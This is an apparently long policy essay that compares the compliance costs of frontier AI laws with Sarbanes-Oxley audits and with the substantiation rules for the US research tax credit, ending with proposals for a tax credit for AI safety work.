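In 2021, when the AI Act was still a draft, European Commission staff and a critic disagreed about whether to count the cost of a quality management system, meaning the internal procedures a company uses to make sure it follows the rules. The critic, Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation of technology, included it. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left it out because most companies making AI already had such a system, and thought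 that including it would be "misleading". The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) puts a quality management system at about €330,000 and the technical documentation for a high-risk AI system at €20,000 to €30,000. Including the quality management system therefore makes the paperwork look more than ten times as expensive. Leaving it out is reasonable for an established company, but a start-up may not have such a system.

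### Estimates for frontier models

The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were tougher than the other versions under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the estimate was about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. This included €362,500 for internal tests by five people over three months, about €101,000 for outside evaluation, and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the total rises to €1.4 million but is a smaller share of the investment, at 0.07%, because the investment is much larger.

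Two assumptions lower these percentages. The Future Society assumed that every company already had a team attacking its own models, so it counted only the five people added to that team. It also counted the full price of the chips as investment in a single model. For a model the size of GPT-4, hardware makes up about €413 million of the €457 million. A developer that rents its chips or reuses them for the next model invests less in each model, so compliance is a larger share of that investment.

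Outside evaluation has also become more thorough since 2023. The Future Society assumed ten days of an expert's time per month, at $3,000 a day, for one to three months. Apollo Research plans to have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that is about 500 person-days, which would cost $1.5 million at The Future Society's rate.

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a much narrower task. Companies would report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and answer questions about their security and test results. The Federal Register notice (2024) puts the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. The department thought at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, none of them small. The proposal would have required companies to report the results of safety tests but not to run any, so the figure leaves out the safety work. President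 Trump has since revoked the executive order behind the proposal.

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies and gets 333 hours each; with five companies, it would be 1,000 each. Three trade associations told the department that its estimate was far too low. They had an interest in a high figure because their members would have had to do the reporting, but official estimates of this kind have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Of the 200 estimates reviewed, one was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by over 12 million hours.

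Will Rinehart of AEI, a think tank, opposed New York's RAISE bill. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked leading language models to read the June 2025 version of the bill, which has since been amended, and estimate how long a frontier company would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in later years. At $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists used for a lawyer in another study, the highest estimate comes to about $283,000, or 0.06% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

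Rinehart, a critic of regulation, arrived at a smaller sum than campaigners who wanted more of it. His total counts only hours of work, so it omits an auditor's fee, although the bill then required audits. It is also hard to know how accurate the chatbots' estimates are. When he asked three of them about the Commerce proposal, which officials put at 333 hours, ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. Rinehart concludes that officials tend to underestimate burdens, but two of these three estimates are close to the official one. He also treats the wide range of estimates for the RAISE bill as a sign that its costs are unpredictable, but it may only mean that chatbots are bad at estimating them.

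The official figures for SB 53 cover the state's costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff and outside consultants to review incident reports and enforce the law, based on a July 2025 draft that still included audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee discussed the burden on developers when it analysed the earlier SB 1047, and called the requirements "not onerous", in part because they covered only models that cost over $100 million in computing power. That threshold is a good reason to think developers could afford to comply, but it doesn't show how much they would have paid.

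Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a different kind of evidence. Every frontier developer would publish a small "analog" of its large model, with the same training data and a similar design, so that outsiders could do safety research on it. The researchers work at Martian, an AI company, and present the idea as a cheap alternative to heavier regulation. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. Doubling that to pay for staff would bring it to 0.2%.

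The staff allowance would pay for roughly ten weeks of the research scientist in The Future Society's estimate, which would have to cover checking that the analog was safe to publish, documenting it and filing a compliance report. The computing estimate looks low too. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations by the formula *C* ≈ 6*ND*. A modern chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 500,000 hours, but Upadhyay and colleagues allow 5,700 for this step. At the $12.29 an hour they use, 500,000 hours would cost about $6 million. A more efficient design would cost less, as would training on a sample of the data, if the rule permitted it.

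| Estimate | Result | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society, draft EU Act | €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model | Extra tests, outside evaluation, documentation | Tests the company already runs, protection of secrets, delay |
| Federal Register, Commerce proposal | 5,000 hours a year for all companies | Reporting | Safety tests, outside review, delay |
| Rinehart, RAISE bill | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | Staff time | Auditors' fees, delay |
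| Upadhyay and colleagues, analog models | $92,759 per analog | Mostly computing | Most staff time, delay |

For a large company, delay could cost more than everything else combined. SecureBio's standard often calls for 20 working days or more to evaluate a model. A product that earns $1 billion a year brings in about $77 million in four weeks. The company may only postpone that income, though it could lose some of it permanently if customers go to a rival. This may help explain why OpenAI gave SecureBio four days. But if the evaluators work alongside the developer's own testers instead of starting after everyone else has finished, the delay could be close to zero, at least when they find nothing wrong.

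### Four kinds of small developer

People who worry about small developers can mean very different companies. One is a young laboratory that has raised a lot of money and spent it on a very large training run. With revenue of $20 million, it would be much smaller than OpenAI and exempt from most of SB 53, but still subject to most of the European duties. If it spent $200 million on training, a $2 million compliance bill would be 10% of its revenue but only 1% of its training costs, so it could probably find the money. Staffing may be harder, because the engineer who can explain the tests is likely to be helping build the next model.

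Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. AI Alliance's *RAISE Act Campaign* called the 2025 bill "unworkable" for developers who publish such models, since they can't foresee every misuse but would have had to judge whether the risk was "unreasonable". IBM and Meta, both large companies, founded the alliance to promote open AI. The amended act is much closer to SB 53, which has no such test. Open publication saves the cost of hosting evaluators, because they can download the model themselves. However, users can remove the filter, so a record of 490 refusals would be of little use. The developer would need evidence about what the model can do without any safeguards, and it can't recall the files if that evidence is wrong.

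The American threshold adds the computing power used for later modifications to that used for the original training, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes, so a small firm that makes minor changes to another company's very large model could be unsure whether it has become a frontier developer. EU guidance from 2025 is clearer, and generally gives a modifying firm a provider's duties only if its changes used more than a third of the original computing power. In either case, the firm can test what it changed, but the records of the original training belong to the original developer.

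Ordinary start-ups, which train small models or build products on large ones, fall below every threshold in the American frontier laws and have no obligations under them. New York's act also excludes academic research at accredited universities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Broader laws can still affect these start-ups. Rinehart's warning that AI legislation could cost billions of dollars rests mostly on Californian privacy rules that might cover as many as 52,326 businesses, whereas the frontier laws cover perhaps a dozen. Customers may also ask start-ups for safety records, whether or not the law requires them.

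### How the burden changes with size

If compliance costs every company $2 million a year, a firm with $20 billion in annual revenue pays 0.01% of its revenue, a firm with $500 million pays 0.4%, and a firm with $20 million pays 10%. As a share of revenue, the smallest firm pays a thousand times as much as the largest.

This exaggerates the difference, because a company with more models has more to test and record. A slightly better description of the yearly cost is

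*C* = *F* + *m*(*a* + *rb*)

where *F* is the cost of things the company needs only once, *m* is the number of models it releases, *a* is the paperwork for each model, *r* is the number of risks it tests for and *b* is the cost of testing and documenting one risk in one model. Say that *F* is $600,000, *a* is $200,000 and *b* is $100,000, with four risks. A small firm with one model pays $1.2 million, which is 6% of $20 million. A large firm with ten models pays $6.6 million, or 0.033% of $20 billion. The small firm's burden is now about 180 times as heavy, which is still a lot.

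The safety framework, the secure storage and the compliance officer belong mostly in *F*. Storage is cheap, since 500 transcripts of single answers would fit on any laptop, but people have to organise and read them. Redaction and reviewer visits increase with the number of reports and models. A small firm usually has to run at least a quick test to find out that a risk is absent, so having a model that does less may not let it test for fewer risks.

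The Future Society's figures suggest that most of the cost per model is fixed. Its estimate of compliance costs rises only 1.7 times when computing power grows a hundredfold. But that small increase follows from its assumption that internal testing takes a third longer for every tenfold increase in computing power. Nobody has measured how these costs grow at real AI companies.

### What happened with Sarbanes-Oxley

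Documentation costs have been measured for company accounts. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment. The controls are the procedures that catch errors before they reach the published accounts, so the auditor checks how a company produces its numbers as well as the numbers. An audit of a developer's safety practices would be similar.

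Small companies paid proportionately far more than large ones to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reports the main result of a 2006 GAO study, and RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* gives the steps in between.

| Market value of the company | Median audit fee per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| $75 million or less | $1.14 |
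| $75 million to $250 million | $0.56 |
| $250 million to $500 million | $0.40 |
| $500 million to $700 million | $0.30 |
| $700 million to $1 billion | $0.25 |
| More than $1 billion | $0.13 |

The smallest companies paid nearly nine times as much in total audit fees as the largest, relative to revenue, though companies would have paid part of these fees without the act. CFO reports GAO's view that small firms paid more because they had little experience with formal controls. Many AI start-ups would similarly have little experience with formal safety records.

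In 2010, Congress exempted companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares from the auditor's attestation, and in 2012 it exempted many young companies. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examines a sample of 98 companies that outgrew the exemption. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared early, and rose by another $47,000 the year after. GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent all public companies.

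Individual companies can pay much more. A biotechnology firm told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. At a 2025 hearing, Republican congresswoman Ann Wagner argued that the attestation can cost a small company over $1 million a year (Ho, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*). Her figure is compatible with GAO's median, but a lawmaker who used it alone would overestimate what a typical company pays.

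A survey in the same GAO report gives some idea of which costs are fixed. Companies with a single location spent about $700,000 a year on internal compliance, while those with ten or more spent about $1.6 million. Companies with revenue above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million, compared with $1 million to $1.3 million for those with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion. Costs grew with size and complexity, but much more slowly than revenue. If AI developers are similar, with models in place of locations, the formula above is a better estimate than a flat $2 million.

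GAO also found that internal costs are hard to isolate, because the staff and software involved also serve other purposes. AI developers will have the same problem, because engineers keep test logs both to debug their models and to satisfy reviewers, and any division of the cost between the two is partly arbitrary.

### What the exemption did

The exempt companies saved money, and some spent it on research. The effect on the accuracy of their accounts is less clear. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies had to correct material errors in their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of audited companies of the next size up, 4% of the young companies that Congress exempted in 2012, and 1.5% of the largest companies. Exempting small established companies doesn't seem to have done obvious damage. The young companies did worse, but they might have made more mistakes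 even if an auditor had checked their controls.

Investors may have demanded higher returns to make up for the missing assurance. Several studies that GAO reviewed found signs of a higher cost of capital at the young exempt companies, such as shares sold too cheaply when they went public. Claims Journal (2011) reported that when Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission whether to extend relief to companies with $75 million to $250 million in public shares, the Commission's staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of protection. Whitehouse (2017) describes a later study that suggested investors were no better off with the exemption.

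The attestation is an imperfect check. In one study of companies whose accounts later proved unreliable, auditors had criticised the controls of only 34% and given the rest a favourable opinion. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI audits, but such a young profession is unlikely to do better.

Evidence that it was fairly safe to exempt small firms from Sarbanes-Oxley audits is weak evidence for exempting small AI developers. A small company's false accounts mostly hurt its own investors and lenders, so the possible loss is smaller when the company is smaller, and investors can demand a better return for the risk. If a small developer's model helps somebody make a biological weapon, the damage doesn't depend on the developer's revenue, and the victims had no chance to demand anything in return for the risk.

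### Ways to reduce the burden

An exemption by revenue removes the cost for small firms. It also answers much of the complaint that the American laws entrench large companies, since a rival with less than $500 million in revenue has very few duties under them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York switched to a revenue test too. But a revenue test misses well-funded laboratories with few customers, and a company that crosses the threshold takes on all the extra duties at once. GAO's figures suggest that companies can manage such a sudden increase, though the companies in those figures already had audited accounts and knew roughly what to expect.

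Graduated duties make the jump in requirements less abrupt. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out basic duties for every provider, such as technical documentation and a summary of the training content, and adds risk assessment and incident reports for models with systemic risk. The difficulty is choosing what to grade by. Omaar (2024) raised this objection to the Commerce proposal for the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warning that computing thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. The objection supports a better measure of danger at least as much as it supports fewer rules. Regulators could require an inexpensive first test of every model above a modest size and ask for more only if the result was worrying, but a developer could pass by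 running the test badly.

Templates, such as STREAM's three-page form for biology and chemistry tests, save a small firm from having to work out what a good record looks like. But a form does little to reduce the cost of the $300,000 test, and people tend to stop once they have filled in every box, so they may leave out a novel danger that the form doesn't cover. Using AI systems to draft the records could further reduce the cost of writing, though it has its own problems.

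A shared evaluator could reduce what each developer spends on testing. If ten companies evenly split the $1 million cost of developing a set of biology tests, each pays $100,000 plus the cost of its own runs. Small firms would also get expertise they couldn't hire. But there are few good evaluators, and the large developers already keep them busy. Companies that rely on the same tests would also miss the same dangers, and developers could learn to train their models to pass those tests.

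Companies that operate in several states would also save money if the laws matched. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* suggests that a single federal framework could reduce the burden. It also finds that the state measures that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice, while the more demanding bills failed. This is probably the main reason the current laws cost large developers little. Such laws add little safety at companies that already do what they require. The gain comes from companies that would otherwise have done less or stopped.

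Governments could instead pay part of the cost. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that a tax on the AI sector could provide steady money for oversight, and that even small firms can often comply with a new tax without hiring a compliance team because they already file taxes. A public body could use the money to test small developers' models for free. But the tax might be hard to define, and the sector would lobby over its terms. Public funding can also disappear. The draft of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations analysed made a planned public computing cluster depend on a later appropriation, and the state expected to spend $2.5 million designing the cluster before anyone built it.

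The case for relief is strongest for expenses that don't depend on a small firm's model, such as working out the format of a report or complying with three versions of the same rule. Relief from these would barely reduce public safety. The case is weakest for the tests themselves. A company that can afford a $100 million training run can afford a $1 million evaluation, and if its model is dangerous, outsiders need the results as much as they would from Google. If a firm can't pay, a subsidised test is better than none. If the government pays the firm to do the work itself, it also has to check that the firm did the work and didn't just relabel existing work.

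## How tax authorities make firms prove research spending

Since 1981, the United States has offered a research credit that lets firms subtract part of their research spending from their tax bills. The country's tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), therefore has decades of experience with relabelling, in which firms describe ordinary spending as research. An IRS examiner has to decide from payroll figures and a description of the work whether the staff actually did research.

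When a developer publishes a safety claim, it is mostly up to doubters to find its flaws. In tax law, the claimant must prove its claim, a duty known as substantiation. Judge Michael Brennan (2023) explains in *Little Sandy Coal Co. Inc. v. Commissioner*, a dispute over a shipbuilder's credits, that courts read tax credits narrowly and that taxpayers must show they are entitled to them. A firm that can't do so loses the credit, even if the IRS has no evidence against it. The rules require records "in sufficiently usable form and detail" to show that the spending qualifies, but the accounting firm KPMG notes that they don't prescribe a particular type. A firm can rely on time sheets, laboratory notes or emails, but it may only learn in court whether they were good enough.

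### The four-part test

The IRS's *Instructions for Form 6765* (2025) set out four tests, which a firm must apply separately to each "business component". A business component is a product, process, computer program, technique, formula or invention that the firm sells or uses, such as a developer's filter for hazardous biology requests.

| Test | What the firm must show | What might prove it for the filter |
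|---|---|---|
| Research expense | It spent the money to resolve a technical uncertainty about developing or improving the component | A dated note of what the engineers did not know, such as whether a smaller filter would catch reworded requests |
| Technological information | The work relied on natural science, engineering or computer science | Design documents and code |
| Business component | It meant to use the results in a new or improved product or process | A product plan that includes the filter |
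| Process of experimentation | At least 80% of the research activities belonged to a process of evaluating alternatives | Test plans, results for each design, and the reasons for keeping or dropping it |

The last test is often the hardest. According to Brennan, the firm should form a hypothesis, test it, analyse the results, and then refine the hypothesis or replace it. The 80% rule is

*E* / *R* ≥ 0.8

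where *R* measures all the research activities on the component and *E* measures those that formed part of the experimentation. The firm can measure both by cost or on another reasonable basis, as long as it is consistent. Ordinary production stays out of both numbers.

Under the shrinking-back rule, a firm whose whole product fails the tests can apply them to a smaller part of it. For example, a chatbot might fail because most of the work on it was routine, while its biology filter passes. The firm can use the rule only if its records separate the filter from the rest of the product.

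Some work never qualifies for the US research tax credit, including routine quality control, research after commercial production begins, research outside the United States, and adapting a product to one customer's needs. Engineers who compare five designs for a filter are probably experimenting. Running 500 harmful requests through the finished filter to confirm that it stops 99% of them looks more like quality control, although it could qualify if the engineers were still deciding whether the design was right. Safety reviewers would probably care most about the test of the finished filter, so the records that support a tax claim may not be the ones they need.

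The credit also excludes research that someone else funds. KPMG's *U.S. Tax Court* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Tax Court largely denied an architectural partnership's credits after analyzing this exclusion in detail. A laboratory that tests filters for a fee might also be denied the credit, because its client is paying for the research.

None of the four tests depends on whether the product improved. An engineer who tries five filters and finds that none works has still done qualifying research. This makes sense for a research subsidy, because nobody would need to experiment if success were certain. But even a perfectly documented claim shows only that the firm spent the money and did the work.

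### One engineer and one contractor

Suppose that a firm pays an engineer $400,000 a year, and she spends 70% of her time on experiments with safeguards. It also pays a contractor $100,000 to run some of the experiments. The IRS generally counts 65% of what a firm pays a contractor for research, so the firm's qualifying expenses are

0.70 × $400,000 + 0.65 × $100,000 = $345,000

Firms can choose a simplified method for working out the credit, which Parker Tax Publishing's *Poultry Processor Scores Partial Win on Research Credits in Tax Court* (2026) describes. The credit is

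0.14 × (*Q* − *A*/2)

where *Q* is this year's qualifying expenses and *A* is their average over the previous three years. If *A* is $200,000, the credit is 14% of $245,000, or $34,300. The firm must then reduce its tax deduction for research by the amount of the credit, or choose to take only 79% of the credit, which is $27,097.

If a firm claims 70% of an engineer's $400,000 pay as research spending, payroll records prove the pay but not the 70%. A time sheet entry of "safeguards, six hours" shows how long the engineer says she worked, but she might have spent those hours answering customers' questions about safeguards. Her test plans and results show that she experimented, but usually not for how long. The firm therefore needs both kinds of record and a way to link them. For example, if she records six hours against a project number, and the folder with that number contains a dated plan,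 the results for two filters and her reason for dropping one, an examiner can check the time sheet against the folder.

Suppose each percentage point of an employee's time spent on experiments adds $560 to her firm's research tax credit, up to 79%. At 80%, a special rule treats all of her work as research, so the credit rises from $39,340 at 79% to $51,100. That one percentage point, about two and a half working days a year, is worth $11,760. Nobody can distinguish 79% from 80% from memory, and a firm that works out the percentage after the year has ended knows which figure gives it the larger credit.

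The firm also needs records from earlier years. If it can't prove that it had any qualifying expenses in the previous three years, its credit is 6% of this year's total, or $20,700. That is $13,600 less than it would otherwise get, even if its records for this year are perfect.

### Naming the projects on Form 6765

Firms have been able to claim the research tax credit on an original return by reporting total expenses, without naming any projects. Section G of Form 6765 changes this. The IRS left the section optional for tax year 2025 while it took comments on the draft instructions, and made it compulsory from tax year 2026 for firms above certain limits, with the first compulsory filings due in 2027. Plante Moran (2024), an accounting firm, connects the new form to 2021 rules that required more detail from firms amending old returns to claim the credit, which the IRS introduced because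 it believed fraudulent refund claims were increasing.

In Section G, a firm lists its business components in order of spending and reports what it spent on wages, supplies, rented computers and contractors for each one. It divides the wages between people who did the research, people who directly supervised them, and people who directly supported them. A clerk who compiles test data counts as support, but a senior manager who supervises the supervisors falls into none of the three groups, even if she is a scientist. Each component's name must match the one in the firm's books.

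The list must cover at least 80% of qualifying expenses, but the firm never has to list more than 50 components. A developer with 200 equally expensive projects would name 50, covering a quarter of its spending, and report the rest as one total.

A firm can skip Section G on an original return if its qualifying expenses are at most $1.5 million and its average annual receipts over the previous three years are at most $50 million. The firm with one engineer would be exempt unless its average receipts exceeded $50 million. Very young firms are also exempt if they take the credit against payroll taxes, which requires receipts below $5 million this year and none from before the last five years.

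Some large companies can also avoid most of the list. A company with at least $10 million in assets whose audited accounts state its research costs may be able to use a figure from those accounts as a single entry. If that entry covers 80% of its qualifying expenses, the company doesn't have to name any projects. Relying on audited accounts saves the IRS work, but financial auditors check how much a company spent on research and don't usually check whether its engineers were testing a hypothesis.

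Section G should make it harder for a firm to invent projects after an examiner asks about them, because the firm has already reported names and amounts. But the firm keeps the evidence, and it could enter a project it made up before filing as easily as a real one, so the form mainly helps examiners decide which files to request.

### What persuaded judges

In the 1980s Efrem Fudim, an engineer in Milwaukee, developed an early kind of 3D printing that used ultraviolet light to make plastic models from computer designs. He claimed the research tax credit for his own earnings and for the wages he paid his wife and daughter. At trial he had only summaries of how they had spent their time. He said he had thrown away the original records after an earlier audit. In *Fudim v. Commissioner* (1994), Judge Joan Seitz Pate still allowed most of the claim.

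Two patents and letters and scientific articles from the time convinced Pate that Fudim had done real research. She estimated his research hours from his other work. He had earned about $1,500 a day as a consultant, so his consulting income implied 12 days of consulting in 1986, 36 in 1987 and 43 in 1988. Even 43 days is only about 17% of a year of five-day weeks, so Fudim had spent more than 80% of his time on research, although he had no record of the research hours. Our firm might similarly support its 70% with customer invoices or calendar entries that account for the engineer's other 30%.

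Pate also accepted that Fudim's wife, an engineer and programmer, had spent at least 80% of her time on research, because someone with her expertise must have been a substantial help. This is weaker evidence, because her training shows that she could have done the research but not how many hours she worked on it. For his daughter Natalia, Fudim claimed 83.33%, 69.81% and 80.00% of her time in successive years. The two decimal places made these figures look measured, but he gave nothing to support them, not even evidence of her age, her training or what she did. Pate allowed nothing for her wages.

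Judges who estimate expenses in this way rely on the *Cohan* rule, from a 1930 case about a theatre producer who had real business expenses but no receipts. Brennan explains that a court may estimate the cost of research only after the taxpayer proves that qualifying research took place. If our firm could prove the experiments but not the hours, a judge might settle on 50% or 60%, but without proof of the experiments it would get nothing, even if it could prove the hours.

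The shipbuilder in *Little Sandy Coal* had this second problem. It claimed the credit for eleven vessels of kinds it had never built before. Witnesses testified that it was reasonable to attribute 60% of the lead engineer's time to designing and developing them, although the engineer also managed payroll, prepared bids and dealt with customers. A technician estimated that 87% of production workers' time on one tanker went into features that differed from an earlier ship. Brennan wrote that the law requires judges to rely on evidence rather than faith, and that a ship's newness doesn't show how much of the work was experimentation, because people can build new things with familiar methods.

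The company had not divided $609,276 of office wages among the eleven ships. The lower court tried assuming that all of this money paid for experiments on the tanker. Adding the tanker's production wages to the denominator gave

$609,276 / ($609,276 + $2,505,491) = 19.6%

which is far below 80%. Brennan thought that the lower court was wrong to leave production wages out of the numerator automatically, because building a prototype can be part of an experiment. But the company hadn't shown that it used the tanker to test alternatives. The tests it ran on the finished vessels mostly confirmed that they met the customers' specifications.

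The company probably lost credit for some genuine research. One plate on its dry dock went through five designs, and Brennan acknowledged that this work might have qualified. But the company had claimed the credit for whole vessels and had no separate records for their parts, so the court couldn't use the shrinking-back rule. Strict proof rules reduce false claims, but they also penalise firms that did the research but kept few records.

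A firm can also have plenty of data and still lose most of its claim. George's of Missouri raised about 3.5 million chickens a week and tracked its costs to a fraction of a penny. In 2014 it hired a consulting firm, alliantgroup, which interviewed its staff and identified research trials from 2012 to 2014. In *George v. Commissioner*, Judge Greaves (2026) asked "which came first, the research or the research credit study?" The company had claimed more than $4.4 million and kept less than 20% of it, according to *R&D Tax Credits* by the law firm Taft.

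One alleged trial involved Salinomycin, a drug used against a gut parasite. The company said it had been uncertain whether higher doses would work better, but its feed records showed the same dose before and during the trial, so Judge Greaves refused the credit for that trial. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Tax Court Memorandum Decision Awards Limited Research Tax Credits* (2026) reports that certain trials of vaccines, probiotics and genetic lines qualified. According to Taft, reports showed when the company had added some medications at higher levels than usual, and post-mortem examinations of the birds showed that it was testing more. Greaves accepted testimony that filled gaps in these documents, but not testimony that contradicted or replaced them. He also limited the credit to 6% of the qualifying expenses because the company couldn't prove what it had spent on research in earlier years.

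George's had kept its feed records to run its chicken business, long before it considered this claim. That made them good evidence both for the real trials and against the doubtful one. A consultant writing a description for a tax claim is less likely to include evidence against the claim.

Neither the statute nor the regulations require records made when the work was done, and Taft notes that Congress has resisted adding such a rule. But judges now tend to discount testimony without supporting documents. In *Betz v. Commissioner* (2023), a designer of air pollution equipment claimed the credit on 19 projects but had no system for tracking time. The U.S. Tax Court found the testimony unconvincing and denied the credit. In *Moore*, the judge couldn't separate an executive's possible research from his other work. *The Tax Adviser* concludes from *Moore* that firms may still estimate time but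 should tie each estimate to specific activities. Fudim would probably find it harder to win today, at least on his wife's wages.

### How much relabelling gets through

Court cases are a poor guide to how often firms relabel ordinary work as research, because they include only claims that the IRS challenged and the firm defended. Economists have instead looked for signs of relabelling in company accounts, and some tax authorities check claims at random.

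In China, firms could qualify for a corporate tax rate of 15% instead of 25% if their research spending reached a set share of sales, from 3% to 6% depending on their size. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found that many firms reported spending just above the threshold, and that other administrative expenses dropped suddenly at the same point. Some firms had probably relabelled administrative expenses as research. Using an economic model, the paper estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending.

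That percentage may not apply to the American credit, which increases more smoothly with spending. But the American rules have a smaller threshold of their own, at 80% of an employee's time, and firms have a similar reason to end up just above it.

A tax subsidy can increase real research even when firms also relabel other spending as research. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) studied a 2008 change that let somewhat larger British firms use a more generous research subsidy. Firms just below the new size limit, which were eligible, reported more research than firms just above it and also obtained more patents. Patents are useful evidence here because a firm can't get one by relabelling an expense. A tax return alone doesn't show how much of the reported spending is real research and how much is relabelled.

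Britain also has some of the best data on error and fraud. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, first estimated that error and fraud had affected 4.9% of the relief for 2021–22. After checking random samples of claims, it raised the figure to 17.6%, or about £1.3 billion. The rate was about a quarter in the scheme for small and medium-sized firms and less than 5% in the main scheme for large ones.

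Since August 2023, HMRC has required claimants to send a form that describes their projects, breaks down their costs and names any adviser who helped. It estimated that error and fraud fell to 7.8% in 2023–24. The more detailed reporting may have contributed to the fall, but HMRC had also assigned more staff to checking claims, and the government had made the relief less generous for most small firms, which reduced the gain from a false claim. The 7.8% figure was also a projection, not the result of a random sample of that year's claims.

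The number of British claims fell by about a quarter in 2023–24, while the total amount claimed rose slightly, so the firms that stopped claiming must have been mostly small. Some had probably never been entitled to the relief, while others may have decided that a valid claim was no longer worth the effort. The totals don't show how many firms were in each group.

There is less evidence of this kind for the United States. Around 2010, IRS managers were telling examiners that many firms supported their claims with "prepackaged submissions", as quoted in The Tax Adviser, often based on oral testimony and estimates. GAO reviewed the credit in 2009 and recommended that the IRS and taxpayers develop standards of proof that build on firms' normal accounting. The *George* decision supports that approach because the company's ordinary business records were its best evidence.

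### What a claim costs the firm

The IRS estimates that filers other than individuals and businesses spend about 18 hours completing Form 6765 and keeping the records for it. For businesses, the IRS includes this time in its estimate for the whole tax return, so there is no separate official figure for a firm like the one in our example.

As a rough estimate, an engineer who earns $400,000 and works 2,000 hours a year costs $200 an hour. If she spends ten minutes on each of 240 working days recording what she did, that takes 40 hours and costs $8,000, or 23% of the $34,300 credit. Ten minutes a week would cost about $1,600 but produce a less precise record. Most of that saving is probably worth the lost precision, because an examiner cares more about whether the hours match real experiments than about exact start times.

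Some advisers charge a fixed fee and others take a share of the credit. A fixed fee of $10,000 would take 29% of our firm's $34,300 credit but only 3% of one ten times as large. A 20% share would cost our firm $6,860 and give the adviser a reason to make the claim as big as possible. *Research Credits on the Farm*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, warns that some promises to farmers about the credit don't match the law, and advises them to be sceptical when someone offers a large credit for research they didn't know they were doing.

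A firm that listens to such an adviser may not have much to lose. Suppose that it claims a credit of *K* that it isn't entitled to, that the IRS catches the error with probability *q*, and that the penalty is a fraction *p* of the credit. Ignoring interest and fees, the firm's expected gain is

*K*(1 − *q*(1 + *p*))

The usual penalty for an inaccurate return is 20%. At that rate, a firm can expect to gain from a bad claim unless the IRS catches more than 83% of such claims. The 75% penalty for civil fraud lowers that threshold to 57%, but the IRS has to prove fraud. George's paid no penalty for the years in dispute at trial, because the court found that it had relied on alliantgroup in good faith. It's fair not to punish a firm for trusting an apparently competent specialist. But without a penalty, a firm that uses an adviser can expect to gain from a bad claim whenever the IRS might miss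 it.

Defending a valid claim can be very expensive. The U.S. Tax Court's *Tax Court Finds Claimed Research Credits Were Excessive* describes a dispute that took three weeks of trial, with more than 3,500 pages of testimony and 170,000 pages of exhibits. The judge had no doubt that the company had done significant research and development, but still had to decide whether the work met the legal definition and whether the company had proved what it spent. No firm would go through this for $34,300, so if the IRS refused our firm's claim, the firm might give up even if its engineer had spent 70% of her time on experiments.

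More detailed reporting adds to these costs. In comments on an early draft of the new form, the accounting firm Sensiba said that small claims might require too much effort, especially when a company's data doesn't divide wages among projects. The IRS later exempted many small claimants from Section G. This helps the firms whose paperwork costs the most relative to their credit. But in Britain, smaller firms' claims had by far the highest rate of error and fraud. If the same is true in the United States, the IRS will get the least detail about the claims that most need checking.

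## Whether a tax credit for safety work would produce credible records

An AI developer can already claim the ordinary research credit for experiments on a safety filter, on the same terms as for any other software. Two proposals would create a separate tax benefit for safety work. Their backers mainly want developers to do more of this work, but developers would have to prove what they had done to claim the benefit, and outside reviewers might be able to use the same proof. That would work only if the benefit made developers keep better records, tax examiners could check those records, and outsiders could learn something about safety from the results.

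### The two proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a short memo from March 2025, proposes a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public safety framework. The eight eligible areas include alignment, protection against attacks, data privacy and "Human-AI Collaboration". The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, and could consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal Trade Commission on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years.

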